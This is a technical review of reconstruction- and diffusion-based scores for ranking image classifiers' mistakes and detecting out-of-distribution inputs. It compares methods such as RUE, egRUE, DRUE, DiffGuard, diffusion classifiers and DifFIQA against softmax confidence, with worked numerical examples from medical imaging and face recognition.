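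The features may contain useful information that MSP misses, because MSP reduces all 768 of them to one number. For any given image, small changes in the features noticeably affect MSP in only one of 768 directions, so two images can have the same MSP and very different features. Shin and Kim used 20 detectors to test whether those differences are related to the classifier's mistakes.

The table gives the average AUROC for ranking mistakes on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The Mahalanobis score and ViM are OOD detectors that work on features. ViM combines the size of the residual with the classifier's raw outputs. SIRC combines the softmax confidence with a second score, which in this version is the size of the residual.

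| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| ViM | 0.7069 | 0.7761 | 0.7538 |
| SIRC with residual size | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Both OOD detectors do worse than MSP on all three classifiers. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score ranks correct predictions as more uncertain than wrong ones. The results vary so much between classifiers that success with one would be weak evidence of success with another.

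The SIRC row is the most informative because SIRC adds the size of a reconstruction error to the classifier's confidence. By AUROC, this made no practical difference on two classifiers and slightly worsened the ranking on the third. The results were more favourable by excess AURC, which improved from 0.0614 to 0.0593 on ConvNeXt-B and from 0.0875 to 0.0831 on EfficientNet-B4, but worsened from 0.0582 to 0.0601 on ViT-B/16.

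CANARY improved on MSP for all three. It measures how far a residual is from the residuals of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, rather than the residual's size. The average gain was less than 0.01 AUROC for each classifier in the table, though it was larger for classifiers with a weaker MSP. On ImageNet-A, where MSP performs worst, CANARY raised the AUROC of ViT-B/16 only from 0.684 to 0.687.

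Another of Shin and Kim's experiments suggests that better reconstruction does not bring a better ranking. They replaced PCA with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the features from a small number of active units. The autoencoder left 26.2% of the variation in the features unexplained, compared with 27.8% for PCA. But when they measured distances between residuals the same way for both methods, the autoencoder's distances ranked mistakes less well, with an AUROC of 0.726 compared with 0.766 for PCA.

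Classes whose residuals varied more widely tended to have higher error rates, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64 across six classifiers. This hints in favour of reconstruction, but it compares whole classes, and a user could get much the same warning from each class's error rate on a validation set.

All these results concern a classifier's features, which reflect its training on labels. A pixel-based diffusion model lacks that connection to the classifier, so its reconstruction error may well rank the classifier's mistakes less accurately. The error may also contain useful information that the features lack, so only a direct test can show which ranks mistakes better.

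### RUE and egRUE

Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimation (RUE) also uses the classifier but goes back to reconstructing the input. It attaches a decoder to the classifier's encoder, which turns the input into features, and trains the decoder to rebuild the input from those features. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the input and its reconstruction.

The case for RUE assumes that a classifier should do well on inputs that resemble its training data, and that a decoder trained on the same data should reconstruct those inputs well. These assumptions give a reason to expect RUE to flag mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but not mistakes on familiar inputs near a class boundary.

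*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) extends RUE into egRUE, which gives more weight to errors on the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction. Suppose a model reconstructs a patient's age with an error of 0.2 and blood pressure with an error of 0.6, and its prediction depends 90% on age and 10% on blood pressure. RUE adds the errors to get 0.8, mostly from blood pressure. The egRUE score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and age accounts for three quarters of it.

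They tested the scores on a classifier's mistakes, which makes this the closest available evidence on whether reconstruction can rank those mistakes. Two of the datasets came from a health study in Singapore and recorded details such as each participant's age, diet and smoking. One task was to predict lung cancer and the other colorectal cancer. The baseline was the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is highest when they are evenly spread. With only two classes, entropy and MSP always produce the same ranking, so this is in effect a comparison with MSP.

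The table gives the AURC with the reported spread:

| Score | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.024 ± 0.023 | 0.045 ± 0.020 |
| RUE | 0.021 ± 0.011 | 0.049 ± 0.021 |
| egRUE | 0.015 ± 0.006 | 0.044 ± 0.015 |

Plain reconstruction error was slightly better than entropy on one task and slightly worse on the other, and both differences were much smaller than the spread. Weighted reconstruction error did better than the plain version on both tasks. Its AUROC for lung cancer was 0.835, compared with 0.814 for entropy, but with a spread of about 0.1. For colorectal cancer, weighted error and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.812.

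On two tables of patient data, the reconstruction score ranked mistakes about as well as softmax confidence did. That is a respectable result, since many specialised scores do clearly worse. Wang and colleagues did not report whether combining egRUE with entropy would do better than using either alone.

egRUE appeared to have a clearer lead on images. Its AUROC on retinal scans was 0.786, compared with 0.757 for a deep ensemble, the next best method. On blood cell images, it reached 0.930. But neither test set was purely in-distribution, because the researchers added 618 scans from another source to the 1,000 retinal scans and doubled the blood cell set with images from another collection.

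This mixture can make an OOD detector look good at ranking errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of the original images and on 50% of an equal number of added ones. Suppose also that a score places every added image above every original one, but orders the images within each group at random. Within each group, the score separates mistakes from correct answers no better than chance, yet its AUROC for mistakes over the whole set is 0.78.

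The egRUE score detected the images added from a second source with an AUROC of 0.961 for the retinal scans and 0.997 for the blood cells. Part of its apparent success at finding mistakes could therefore come from detecting these added images. The AUROC for finding mistakes among the original images alone would show how much.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of reconstruction error. The proof assumes that the classifier is well trained and that its layers are invertible, meaning that they lose no information.

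Bounding the prediction error between two multiples of the reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful ranking. If the multiples were 0.1 and 10, an input with a reconstruction error of 1 could have a prediction error anywhere from 0.1 to 10. For an input with twice the reconstruction error, the range would be 0.2 to 20, so the prediction for the first input could easily be worse. The assumption of invertible layers is also doubtful, because most classifiers discard information about the input.

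### DRUE

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) starts from that lost information. It uses a classifier that detects signs of glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly from the optic disc and cup, a bright round region. RUE's reconstruction errors were often largest along the blood vessels, which are hard to reconstruct but have little to do with the diagnosis.

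The DRUE method attaches one decoder to the last block of the classifier's encoder and another to the block before it. It scores an image by the difference between the two reconstructions. Details that both decoders fail to restore largely cancel out, so the score reflects what changes in the last block.

DRUE distinguished images from PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs from another source, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. These scores measure OOD detection rather than error ranking, because PAPILA images counted as positive cases whether or not the classifier was right about them.

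The second decoder doesn't seem to explain the win either. A single decoder on the last block, compared directly with the input as in RUE, reached 0.86, and the 0.01 difference from the two-decoder score is well within the reported spread of 0.03 to 0.04. A single decoder on the earlier block reached only 0.68, so the choice of block mattered far more than the subtraction.

Xu and colleagues had DRUE and entropy scores from the same classifier, so they could have compared how well each ranked the classifier's mistakes above its correct predictions. The classifier was 91% accurate on ID images, which implies about 70 mistakes among the 770 in the test set. That sample is small, but it would have been large enough to reveal a gap as wide as the one on PAPILA.

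### Corrupted questions and wrong answers

A language model provides a clear example of a signal performing differently at detecting unusual inputs than at ranking mistakes. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which writes by starting from hidden words and revealing them over several steps. They gave it 400 math word problems, first in their original form and then with typos.

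The errors lowered the model's accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence barely changed, from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC for ranking its answers by confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

A simple detector trained on the model's internal activity could nevertheless separate original questions from ones with typing errors, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But when the researchers used the same detector to rank the model's answers to the corrupted questions, it did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though it was the best calibrated of the scores they compared.

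The detector did not use reconstruction error, and the same model both read and answered the questions. The result therefore shows only that a detector can identify unusual inputs almost perfectly and still have almost no ability to rank mistakes. This happened here because every question in the second set contained typing errors, so a detector of typing errors would flag them all, including the 37% that the model answered correctly.

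Yadav and colleagues argue more generally that the detector's score depends on the question and barely changes with the model's answer, so it cannot help choose between answers. This argument is sound for several answers to one question, but it does not rule out ranking answers to different questions, since some questions are harder than others. In their tests, a readout trained to predict correctness from the question alone had an AUROC of 0.647. Including the model's activity on the answer raised it to 0.720.

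The researchers got a larger improvement by having the model answer each corrupted question ten more times and using the agreement between its answers as the score. This raised the AUROC to 0.842.

Reconstruction error resembles the readout that uses only the question, except that nobody trains it to predict correctness. It might reflect how hard an image is, but it doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. A user can make it depend on that answer by giving the diffusion model the predicted class and having it reconstruct the image as a member of that class.

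## Making the reconstruction depend on the predicted class

Conditional diffusion models accept a class label as a second input, which a classifier can supply. Unconditional detectors such as DDPM-OOD do without one.

Suppose the training values −1 and +1 in the toy case are two classes. An ideal denoiser that receives the label +1 returns +1 for any noisy input. The input 1 then has an error of 0 if the classifier labels it correctly and an error of 4 if the classifier labels it −1. With light noise, an unconditional denoiser would return almost exactly 1 whichever class the classifier predicted, so its error would not reveal the mistake. The same might happen with the blurred cat, because a model that reconstructs it as a dog may change the shape of its ears and muzzle.

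Making the reconstruction depend on the predicted class has limits. If a husky looks exactly like a typical wolf, reconstructing it as a wolf will change very little. The noise must also be strong enough for the label to affect the reconstruction.

### How DiffGuard works

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFGUARD*, built an OOD detector on this idea. An OOD image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong. The method has four steps:

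1. Run the classifier and record its predicted label.
2. Run a deterministic sampler backwards from the image to a noisy version (inversion).
3. Run the sampler forwards to a clean image, steering each step towards the predicted label.
4. Measure the distance between the original image and the result.

Without steering by the label, inversion returns the image nearly unchanged. This makes it a weak unconditional score, but it is useful here because most of the change in a steered reconstruction comes from the label.

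DiffGuard can steer in two ways. In classifier-free guidance, a conditional diffusion model estimates the noise twice, with the label and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without label + ω × (estimate with label − estimate without label)

If the estimates for one pixel are 0.3 with the label and 0.2 without it, a guidance strength ω of 3 gives 0.5. Gao and colleagues found the strength hard to choose because weak guidance leaves OOD images almost unchanged, while strong guidance also distorts ID images. They therefore compute which regions contributed most to the classifier's prediction and apply guidance only there.

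The alternative, classifier guidance, uses an unconditional diffusion model and changes the image in the direction that raises a classifier's probability for the label. It normally requires a separate classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, such a classifier disagreed with the ResNet-50 under test on nearly 35% of images. Gao and colleagues instead use the ResNet-50 for guidance. They apply it to the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image, with random patches cut out. Together, the clean estimate and the cut-outs raised the average AUROC on four OOD datasets from 0.556 to 0.766.

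With classifier guidance, the inversion stops once the noisy image differs from the original by a set amount, typically around step 600 of 1,000. ID images tend to reach that point sooner than OOD images, which leaves the sampler fewer steps to change them. Measuring the difference with network features worked better than using pixels on three of the four OOD datasets, but worse on the other.

The distance also depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, DiffGuard sums the absolute differences between the classifier's raw outputs on the two images. For ImageNet, it uses DISTS, which, like LPIPS, compares the images through a pretrained network.

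### DiffGuard on CIFAR-10

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. DiffNB is an earlier diffusion-based detector that also compares the classifier's outputs before and after denoising.

| Score | CIFAR-100 as OOD | TinyImageNet as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw output | 0.861 | 0.885 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.896 | 0.915 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| DiffNB | 0.898 | 0.918 |
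| DiffGuard | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| DiffGuard with deep ensemble | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| DiffGuard with perfect ID labels | 0.983 | 0.985 |

DiffGuard does far better than DDPM-OOD, which scored about 0.6 on both pairs. Most of that gap probably comes from using a classifier, since the classifier's highest raw output, which needs no diffusion model, already reaches 0.861 and 0.885. DiffGuard's average lead over the nearest-neighbour score is only 0.003.

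For the last row, Gao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a hypothetical one that gives every ID image its true label and every OOD image a random label. The average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.984. Correcting the ID labels can explain only part of this gain, because if the real classifier is wrong on 5% of ID images, changing their scores can raise the AUROC by at most 0.05. The rest must come from the random OOD labels, which tend to fit the images worse than a real classifier's predictions do. For example, a pickup truck might be labeled "frog" instead of "truck".

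A high score on a misclassified ID image is a false alarm in an OOD test, but it is correct when the goal is to rank images by how likely the classifier is to be wrong. DiffGuard may therefore be more useful for finding mistakes than its OOD results suggest, but Gao and colleagues evaluated only OOD detection.

### DiffGuard on ImageNet

On ImageNet, DiffGuard alone does worse than the best classifier-based scores. The table shows results for its version with classifier guidance, for a ResNet-50 classifier. The last column is the average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, so lower is better. ImageNet-O contains images chosen to be difficult for OOD detectors.

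| Score | Species | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.764 | 0.851 | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.808 | 71.7% |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.709 | 0.799 | 73.7% |
| Highest raw output | 0.729 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.409 | 0.735 | 72.2% |
| DiffGuard | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.652 | 0.766 | 79.4% |
| DiffGuard with nearest neighbours | 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.829 | 63.4% |
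| DiffGuard with ViM | 0.745 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 0.724 | 0.826 | 59.7% |
| DiffGuard with highest raw output | 0.760 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.814 | 57.2% |

The combined scores use the classifier-based detector's result when that detector is confident and DiffGuard's for the remaining images. All three combinations outperform both of their components on every dataset. The false-positive rate falls by 8 to 15 percentage points, so DiffGuard evidently provides information that the classifier-based scores lack.

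Some of the gain might come simply from combining two different scores, whichever they are. Combining the nearest-neighbour score with the highest raw output would be a fair control and would take almost no compute.

DiffGuard fails on some ID images, such as dark or single-coloured pictures and objects at an unusual scale, because the diffusion model cannot reproduce them well and so changes them too much. It also fails on some OOD images that change too little because they already resemble the predicted class or because only a small part of the image conflicts with it.

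### Denoising against overconfidence

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection*, use label-guided denoising to counter overconfidence, where a classifier gives some OOD images a high probability. They argue that a classifier concentrates on features that separate its classes. Eyes don't help tell cats from dogs, so a classifier may ignore them, even though they help tell animals from other things. It might then call a furry toy a cat because a few patches look like a cat. A diffusion model has to learn the whole image, including the features that all classes share.

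Their method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, up to step 300 of 1,000 for CIFAR images or step 600 for ImageNet photographs.
2. Denoise it under the predicted label.
3. Run the classifier on the original and the reconstruction.
4. Measure how far the classifier's features or raw outputs have moved, using four reconstructions to reduce random variation.

An image of a cat should still look like a cat to the classifier after reconstruction. If the image shows a toy with a few cat-like patches, those patches may not survive, in which case the classifier's outputs change sharply. Comparing the images directly worked poorly, as did comparing features from the classifier's early layers.

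The method's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.930 for CIFAR-10, 0.810 for CIFAR-100 and 0.917 for ImageNet, compared with 0.922, 0.809 and 0.901 for the best baselines. The ImageNet lead came largely from Species, where the method scored 0.850 and the next best method scored 0.774. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the experiment that favoured step 300 used the same OOD datasets as the main CIFAR-10 test.

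These numbers are not directly comparable with DiffGuard's. The two studies report different AUROCs for the nearest-neighbour score on Species, 0.668 and 0.764, although both use ImageNet and a ResNet-50.

Liu, Ren and colleagues also tested error ranking, measuring how well each score separated a CIFAR-100 classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The classifier was about 78% accurate. Their method had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.844 for nearest neighbours, 0.839 for the highest raw output and 0.793 for ViM.

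This is direct evidence that a score using a diffusion model can rank a separate classifier's mistakes. It does not show that plain reconstruction error can do so, because the score measures changes in the classifier's outputs. The test also omitted MSP, the hardest baseline to beat on this task. The lead over nearest neighbours is small, and with about 2,200 mistakes among 10,000 test images, the standard error of a single AUROC is about 0.005.

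### Trying every label

DiffGuard reconstructs an image under one label, while a diffusion classifier reconstructs it under every label and chooses the label with the lowest error, so it needs no separate classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) introduced a version called Diffusion Classifier, which turns an existing conditional diffusion model into a classifier without further training.

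The errors can also provide class probabilities. The derivation starts from Bayes' theorem. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class c given image x is

p(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σ p(x | j)

where the sum runs over all classes j. A diffusion model cannot easily compute p(x | c), the density of the image under class c, but its training objective gives a lower bound on the logarithm:

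log p(x | c) ≥ K − L_c

L_c is the expected squared error under label c, with a particular weight for each noise level, and K is practically the same for every class. If the bound is about equally tight for all classes, K − L_c can stand in for the logarithm. K then cancels:

p(c | x) ≈ exp(−L_c) / Σ exp(−L_j)

The minus signs ensure that a lower error gives a higher probability.

In practice, users often drop the weights, or average over pixels instead of summing. The errors then have an arbitrary scale, and the user has to multiply them by some factor before applying the formula. Suppose an image has errors of 10 as a cat, 11 as a dog and 13 as a fox:

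| Factor | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | less than 0.00001 |

The top class is always the cat, but its probability ranges from barely above chance to nearly 1. A diffusion classifier's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its probabilities are calibrated.

Changing the factor can change which images rank as most doubtful, but only when there are three or more classes. Suppose one image has errors of 0, 1 and 10, and another has errors of 0, 1.5 and 1.5. With a factor of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so the second image is more doubtful. With a factor of 10, the first is more doubtful, because the gap between the two lowest errors then determines the ranking.

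A diffusion classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' errors, so adding the same amount to every error leaves them unchanged. Errors of 110, 111 and 113 give the same probabilities as 10, 11 and 13, even though the model reconstructs the image much less accurately. The classifier can therefore be very confident about an image that it reconstructs badly under every label. An unconditional OOD detector measures the overall level of error, which the probabilities leave out. A user who wants to detect both uncertainty between labels and poor reconstruction would need to record the lowest error as well as the probabilities.

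*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) tests two ways of obtaining calibrated confidence. The first fits the factor to labelled data, but it needs an accurate error estimate for every class. The second works with a faster procedure that eliminates unlikely classes early. It uses the number of error estimates needed to eliminate all but one class, which is higher for difficult images. A fitted curve converted these counts into probabilities, which were fairly well calibrated.

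### Turning votes into an uncertainty

In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty by the disagreement between noise draws. For each image, they use 501 draws at random noise levels and reuse them for every label. This makes the comparison between labels more precise, because an unusually difficult noise pattern raises the error under all of them.

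For each draw, the label with the lowest error gets one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. Favero and colleagues found that voting classified images more accurately than averaging the errors. They suggest that heavy noise produces large, variable errors that can dominate an average, whereas each draw has only one vote.

The uncertainty is the entropy of the vote shares. If 451 of the 501 votes go to one of two labels, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the vote is 260 to 241, it is 0.999 bits, close to the maximum of 1. A 90% vote share does not mean a 90% chance of being right. All the votes come from the same model and the same image, so a small but consistent bias could give the wrong label nearly every vote.

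Favero and colleagues tested the method's ability to recognise melanoma in skin photographs and to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Stable Diffusion did worse than chance on both tasks until they fine-tuned it on medical images. It then reached 94.8% accuracy on the skin images and 85.0% on the X-rays, compared with 95.9% and 91.6% for the best standard classifiers.

Dropping the most uncertain 45% of images raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy to 100% on the skin images and 95% on the X-rays. The model misclassified roughly 306 of the approximately 2,040 X-ray test images, and about 250 of those mistakes were among the images dropped. Dropping the same number of images at random would have removed only about 138 mistakes, so the votes are a good guide to which images this model misclassifies.

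The researchers compared standard classifiers only on accuracy and F1, and did not test their confidence. On the X-rays, a test of confidence might well have favoured the standard classifier. The best one, a ResNet-50, made about 171 mistakes. If dropping 45% of the images removed 115 of those mistakes, it would also reach 95% accuracy on the rest. By the rough bell-curve conversion used earlier, its confidence would only need to rank mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.67 to do this. MSP usually does much better than that on ordinary images.

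### Asking for a second opinion

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Enhancing Discriminative Models via Diffusion Techniques*, use a diffusion classifier only when a standard classifier is unsure:

1. Run the standard classifier and accept its answer if the MSP is above a threshold.
2. Otherwise, take the classifier's five most probable labels.
3. Have Stable Diffusion denoise the image under each label at 30 noise levels.
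4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The full version also describes each label by its alternatives, combines the two noise estimates, and takes a vote over five runs. For most classifiers, the threshold is the MSP that 95% of correctly classified training images exceed.

The full method raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.15% to 77.66%. Across 17 classifiers, the gains ranged from 0.19 to 3.27 percentage points, and weaker classifiers generally gained more. Using the diffusion model to re-examine every image lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 64.39%.

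The number of changed answers explains why the threshold matters. These figures are for a simpler version, without the alternative descriptions or the vote:

| Images re-examined | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,072 with low MSP | 1,638 | 1,101 | +1.07 points |
| All 50,000 | 3,621 | 9,498 | −11.75 points |

By subtraction, on the images with high MSP, the diffusion model changed about four right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. Disagreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence of a mistake when the first classifier is confident. The diffusion model's answer is more useful when that classifier is unsure, so MSP is still needed to choose the images on which to use it.

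Replacing the classifier is also worth considering. Li and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 alone reached 79.31%, better than the ResNet-50 combined with Stable Diffusion.

### When reconstruction removes the evidence

All these methods need the reconstruction to preserve the details that distinguish one class from another. Bertrand and Cardei (2026) tested this on breast X-rays in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*. They trained classifiers to separate benign from malignant lesions, then ran the frozen classifiers on original and reconstructed images of 520 lesions, so any change in the results came from the reconstruction.

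The diffusion model received the lesion's class label and a partly noised image. At a noise strength of 0.5, where 1 means starting from pure noise, reconstruction lowered the AUC for malignancy by 0.253 (95% CI 0.202 to 0.307). For masses, the AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.461, slightly below chance. Reconstruction with two kinds of autoencoder changed the AUC by no more than 0.005.

The loss depended on the amount of noise. These results come from a separate set of runs, which gave a slightly smaller drop at strength 0.5:

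| Noise strength | Change in AUC for malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.004 |
| 0.10 | −0.013 |
| 0.20 | −0.062 |
| 0.35 | −0.166 |
| 0.50 | −0.227 |
| 0.70 | −0.292 |

This makes it difficult to choose a noise level for label-guided scores. Light noise preserves the medical evidence but may give the label too little influence, and adding noise to increase that influence can erase the evidence. If the details that separate benign from malignant tissue disappear, both labels may produce equally good or equally bad reconstructions. Coarser differences survived better. At strength 0.5, the AUC for telling masses from calcifications (small calcium deposits) fell by only 0.105.

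Bertrand and Cardei did not use reconstruction error to detect mistakes, so their study does not measure how much worse such a score would perform. They also trained a fairly small diffusion model from scratch on about 2,500 lesions, and a stronger model might preserve more detail. Favero and colleagues got good results on skin images and chest X-rays, which shows that the loss is not inevitable in medical imaging.

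Before building a detector, a user can run the same check by reconstructing labelled validation images at several noise levels, running the frozen classifier on the reconstructions, and comparing its AUC with its AUC on the originals. If the AUC drops sharply at the noise level required for the score, the reconstruction is discarding evidence that the classifier uses.

### The cost per label

DiffGuard reconstructs each image under a single label, so its running time does not grow with the number of classes. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, it took about 20 seconds per image with classifier guidance and 60 steps. Using a latent diffusion model with 25 steps reduced this to about 1.9 seconds but lowered the average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.766 to 0.710.

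A diffusion classifier needs one function evaluation for each label at each noise draw. The medical classifier of Favero and colleagues uses two labels and 501 draws, so it needs 1,002 evaluations per image. These took 3.72 seconds on an A100 GPU, or about 1.9 seconds per label. At that rate, ten labels would take about 19 seconds per image and 1,000 labels about half an hour.

Restricting the labels reduces computation the most. With five labels and 30 noise levels, the simpler version of the second-opinion method needs 150 evaluations per re-examined image. The full version needs 1,500, because it uses two descriptions of each label and five runs. Only about 16% of images fall below the ResNet-50's threshold and are re-examined, so the full version averages about 240 evaluations per image across all images.

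The reported running time looks too low. Li and colleagues say that processing all 50,000 images took 0.252 hours, compared with 0.209 hours for the ResNet-50 alone. The extra 155 seconds would have to cover at least 1.2 million evaluations, or about 7,800 per second. They also say that a conventional diffusion classifier can take up to two hours for one ImageNet image. If that covers 1,000 labels at 1,000 noise levels each, the speed is only about 140 evaluations per second. At that speed, the full version would take about 11 seconds for each image it re-examines.

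## Using reconstructions as a quality score or an error bar

Researchers can tie a reconstruction to a classifier by giving the diffusion model a predicted class, or by comparing how the network that will use the image represents the original and the reconstruction. Face recognition researchers use the second method to score image quality. In medical imaging and physics, where the true image is often unknown, researchers instead generate several reconstructions and treat their spread as an error bar.

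### Scoring a face by the stability of its embedding

A face recogniser turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person. It declares a match if two embeddings are similar enough. The people it has to recognise usually do not appear in its training data, so it has no classes for them and cannot use a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a warning. It can instead use a quality score to decide when to reject a poor photograph or ask for another. Quality here means usefulness for recognition, which can differ from how good the photograph looks to a person.

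Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2023), in *DifFIQA*, propose a score based on the idea that a good photograph keeps nearly the same embedding when a diffusion model adds noise to it and removes it. The method works as follows:

1. Make a mirror image of the photograph.
2. Add noise to both images, up to step 5 of a 1,000-step schedule.
3. Denoise both in five steps.
4. Pass the original, the mirror image, and the noisy and restored versions of each through the recogniser.
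5. Compute the cosine similarity between the original's embedding and each of the other five, and average the results.
6. Repeat with fresh noise, ten times in total, and average again.

A higher score means better quality. The mirror image helps detect faces turned to one side, because mirroring changes them more than it changes a face looking straight ahead.

The method adds noise only up to step 5, a noise level of about 0.03 on the schedule that Ho and colleagues used. This is well below the levels that work best for most OOD detectors. Adding noise up to step 20 made the score worse.

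### Why the embedding ties the score to the task

Suppose an image has two pixels and the recogniser uses only the first. A reconstruction that changes the second pixel by 1 has a squared pixel error of 1, but its embedding stays the same. A reconstruction that changes the first pixel by 0.5 has a squared pixel error of only 0.25, but its embedding changes. Pixel error therefore ranks the harmless change as worse. In a real photograph, the ignored pixels might show a patterned wall behind the face.

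The embedding also makes the score specific to one recogniser, whereas pixel error is the same for every recogniser. Babnik and colleagues note that some blurred photographs get fairly high scores, perhaps because they show the face from the front and still contain enough detail for recognition.

However, the score doesn't account for facial differences that the recogniser misses. A sharp photograph of someone's identical twin may have a stable embedding and still produce a false match.

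### Discarding the worst photographs

Babnik and colleagues tested whether a recogniser makes fewer mistakes when it discards the photographs with the lowest scores. They allowed one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured how often the recogniser wrongly rejected two photographs of the same person. They divided the average false-rejection rate over a range of discard rates by the rate before any discarding. If the rate falls in a straight line from 4% to 2%, for example, its average is 3% and the ratio is 0.75. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that discarding made no difference on average.

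The comparison covered ten rival scores, seven datasets and four recognisers. The table shows overall averages for some of the methods. DifFIQA(R) is a faster version, described later in this section.

| Method | Basis of the score | Discarding up to 20% | Discarding up to 30% | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceQgen | Restoration by another kind of generative model, without the recogniser | 0.853 | 0.795 | 42 ms |
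| MagFace | Length of the embedding | 0.825 | 0.764 | 1.1 ms |
| FaceQAN | Resistance to adversarial attacks | 0.752 | 0.685 | 334 ms |
| CR-FIQA | Distance to the person's class centre, relative to the nearest other centre | 0.757 | 0.680 | 0.15 ms |
| DifFIQA | Stability under noising and denoising | 0.759 | 0.682 | 1,075 ms |
| DifFIQA(R) | Prediction of the DifFIQA score | 0.752 | 0.677 | 1.2 ms |

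DifFIQA works, but CR-FIQA does marginally better and is about 7,000 times faster. CR-FIQA measures how clearly a face belongs to one class rather than another, which makes it the closest of these methods to ordinary classifier confidence. So a score much like a classifier's margin did as well as full diffusion reconstruction.

FaceQgen, the competing method that restores faces without using the recogniser, did much worse. This fits the argument for measuring in the embedding space, but FaceQgen also uses a different generative model and scoring rule. Computing pixel error and embedding similarity on the same DifFIQA reconstructions would be a cleaner test.

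It is also unclear how much the denoising contributes. On four datasets with one recogniser, DifFIQA scored 0.702. The score rose to 0.713 without the mirror image and to 0.710 without the noising step. The paper does not report a version without the denoising, which takes 842 of the 1,075 milliseconds of runtime. A score based only on the noisy copies and the mirror image would be an obvious baseline, since neither needs a diffusion model.

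DifFIQA helps more with some causes of error than with others. With the ArcFace recogniser, it scored 0.546 on XQLFW, a dataset with large differences in image quality, compared with 0.642 for CR-FIQA. On CALFW, which pairs photographs of people at different ages, DifFIQA scored 0.900 and CR-FIQA 0.891. A likely reason is that two excellent photographs can still be hard to match if they were taken decades apart. A score computed from one photograph at a time cannot detect that age gap.

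The averages may include fewer independent results than they seem to. For DifFIQA and nearly all the competing methods, the published scores for ArcFace and another recogniser, CosFace, match to three decimal places on four of the seven datasets. The two recognisers were trained on different data, so the match is surprising and may reflect a copying error.

The study is encouraging but indirect evidence for someone with an ordinary classifier. It shows that a reconstruction-based score can identify inputs on which a recognition network tends to fail. But the test measured only false rejections, although Babnik and colleagues give false matches as a main reason for wanting quality scores. It also did not separate ID photographs from unfamiliar ones, so it does not show that the score can rank ID inputs by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong. Testing that requires the frozen-classifier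 test described earlier, with MSP as the baseline.

### Removing the diffusion model

DifFIQA takes about a second per photograph, so Babnik and colleagues trained a faster network to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They computed DifFIQA scores for roughly two million face images, then fine-tuned a CosFace recogniser to predict the scores directly. The new network, DifFIQA(R), takes 1.2 milliseconds and slightly outperforms the original.

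Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2024) extend this approach in *eDifFIQA*. Before training the fast network, they adjust each DifFIQA score by how close the image's embedding is to the centre of that person's embeddings, because images far from the centre tend to be of lower quality. They trained networks of three sizes, so that users can choose between accuracy and speed, and tested them with six recognisers, including two transformers. They report that the extended method is more accurate than DifFIQA and needs less computation. Some of the new information comes from identity labels, so the improvement is not evidence for diffusion reconstruction alone.

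Distillation solves the speed problem but changes what the score means, because the fast network never reconstructs anything. Babnik and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the link between the score and the noising and denoising, which makes the results harder to interpret. A distilled score may also be unreliable on images unlike those in the network's training set, so anyone who wants to use it to flag unfamiliar inputs would have to test that separately.

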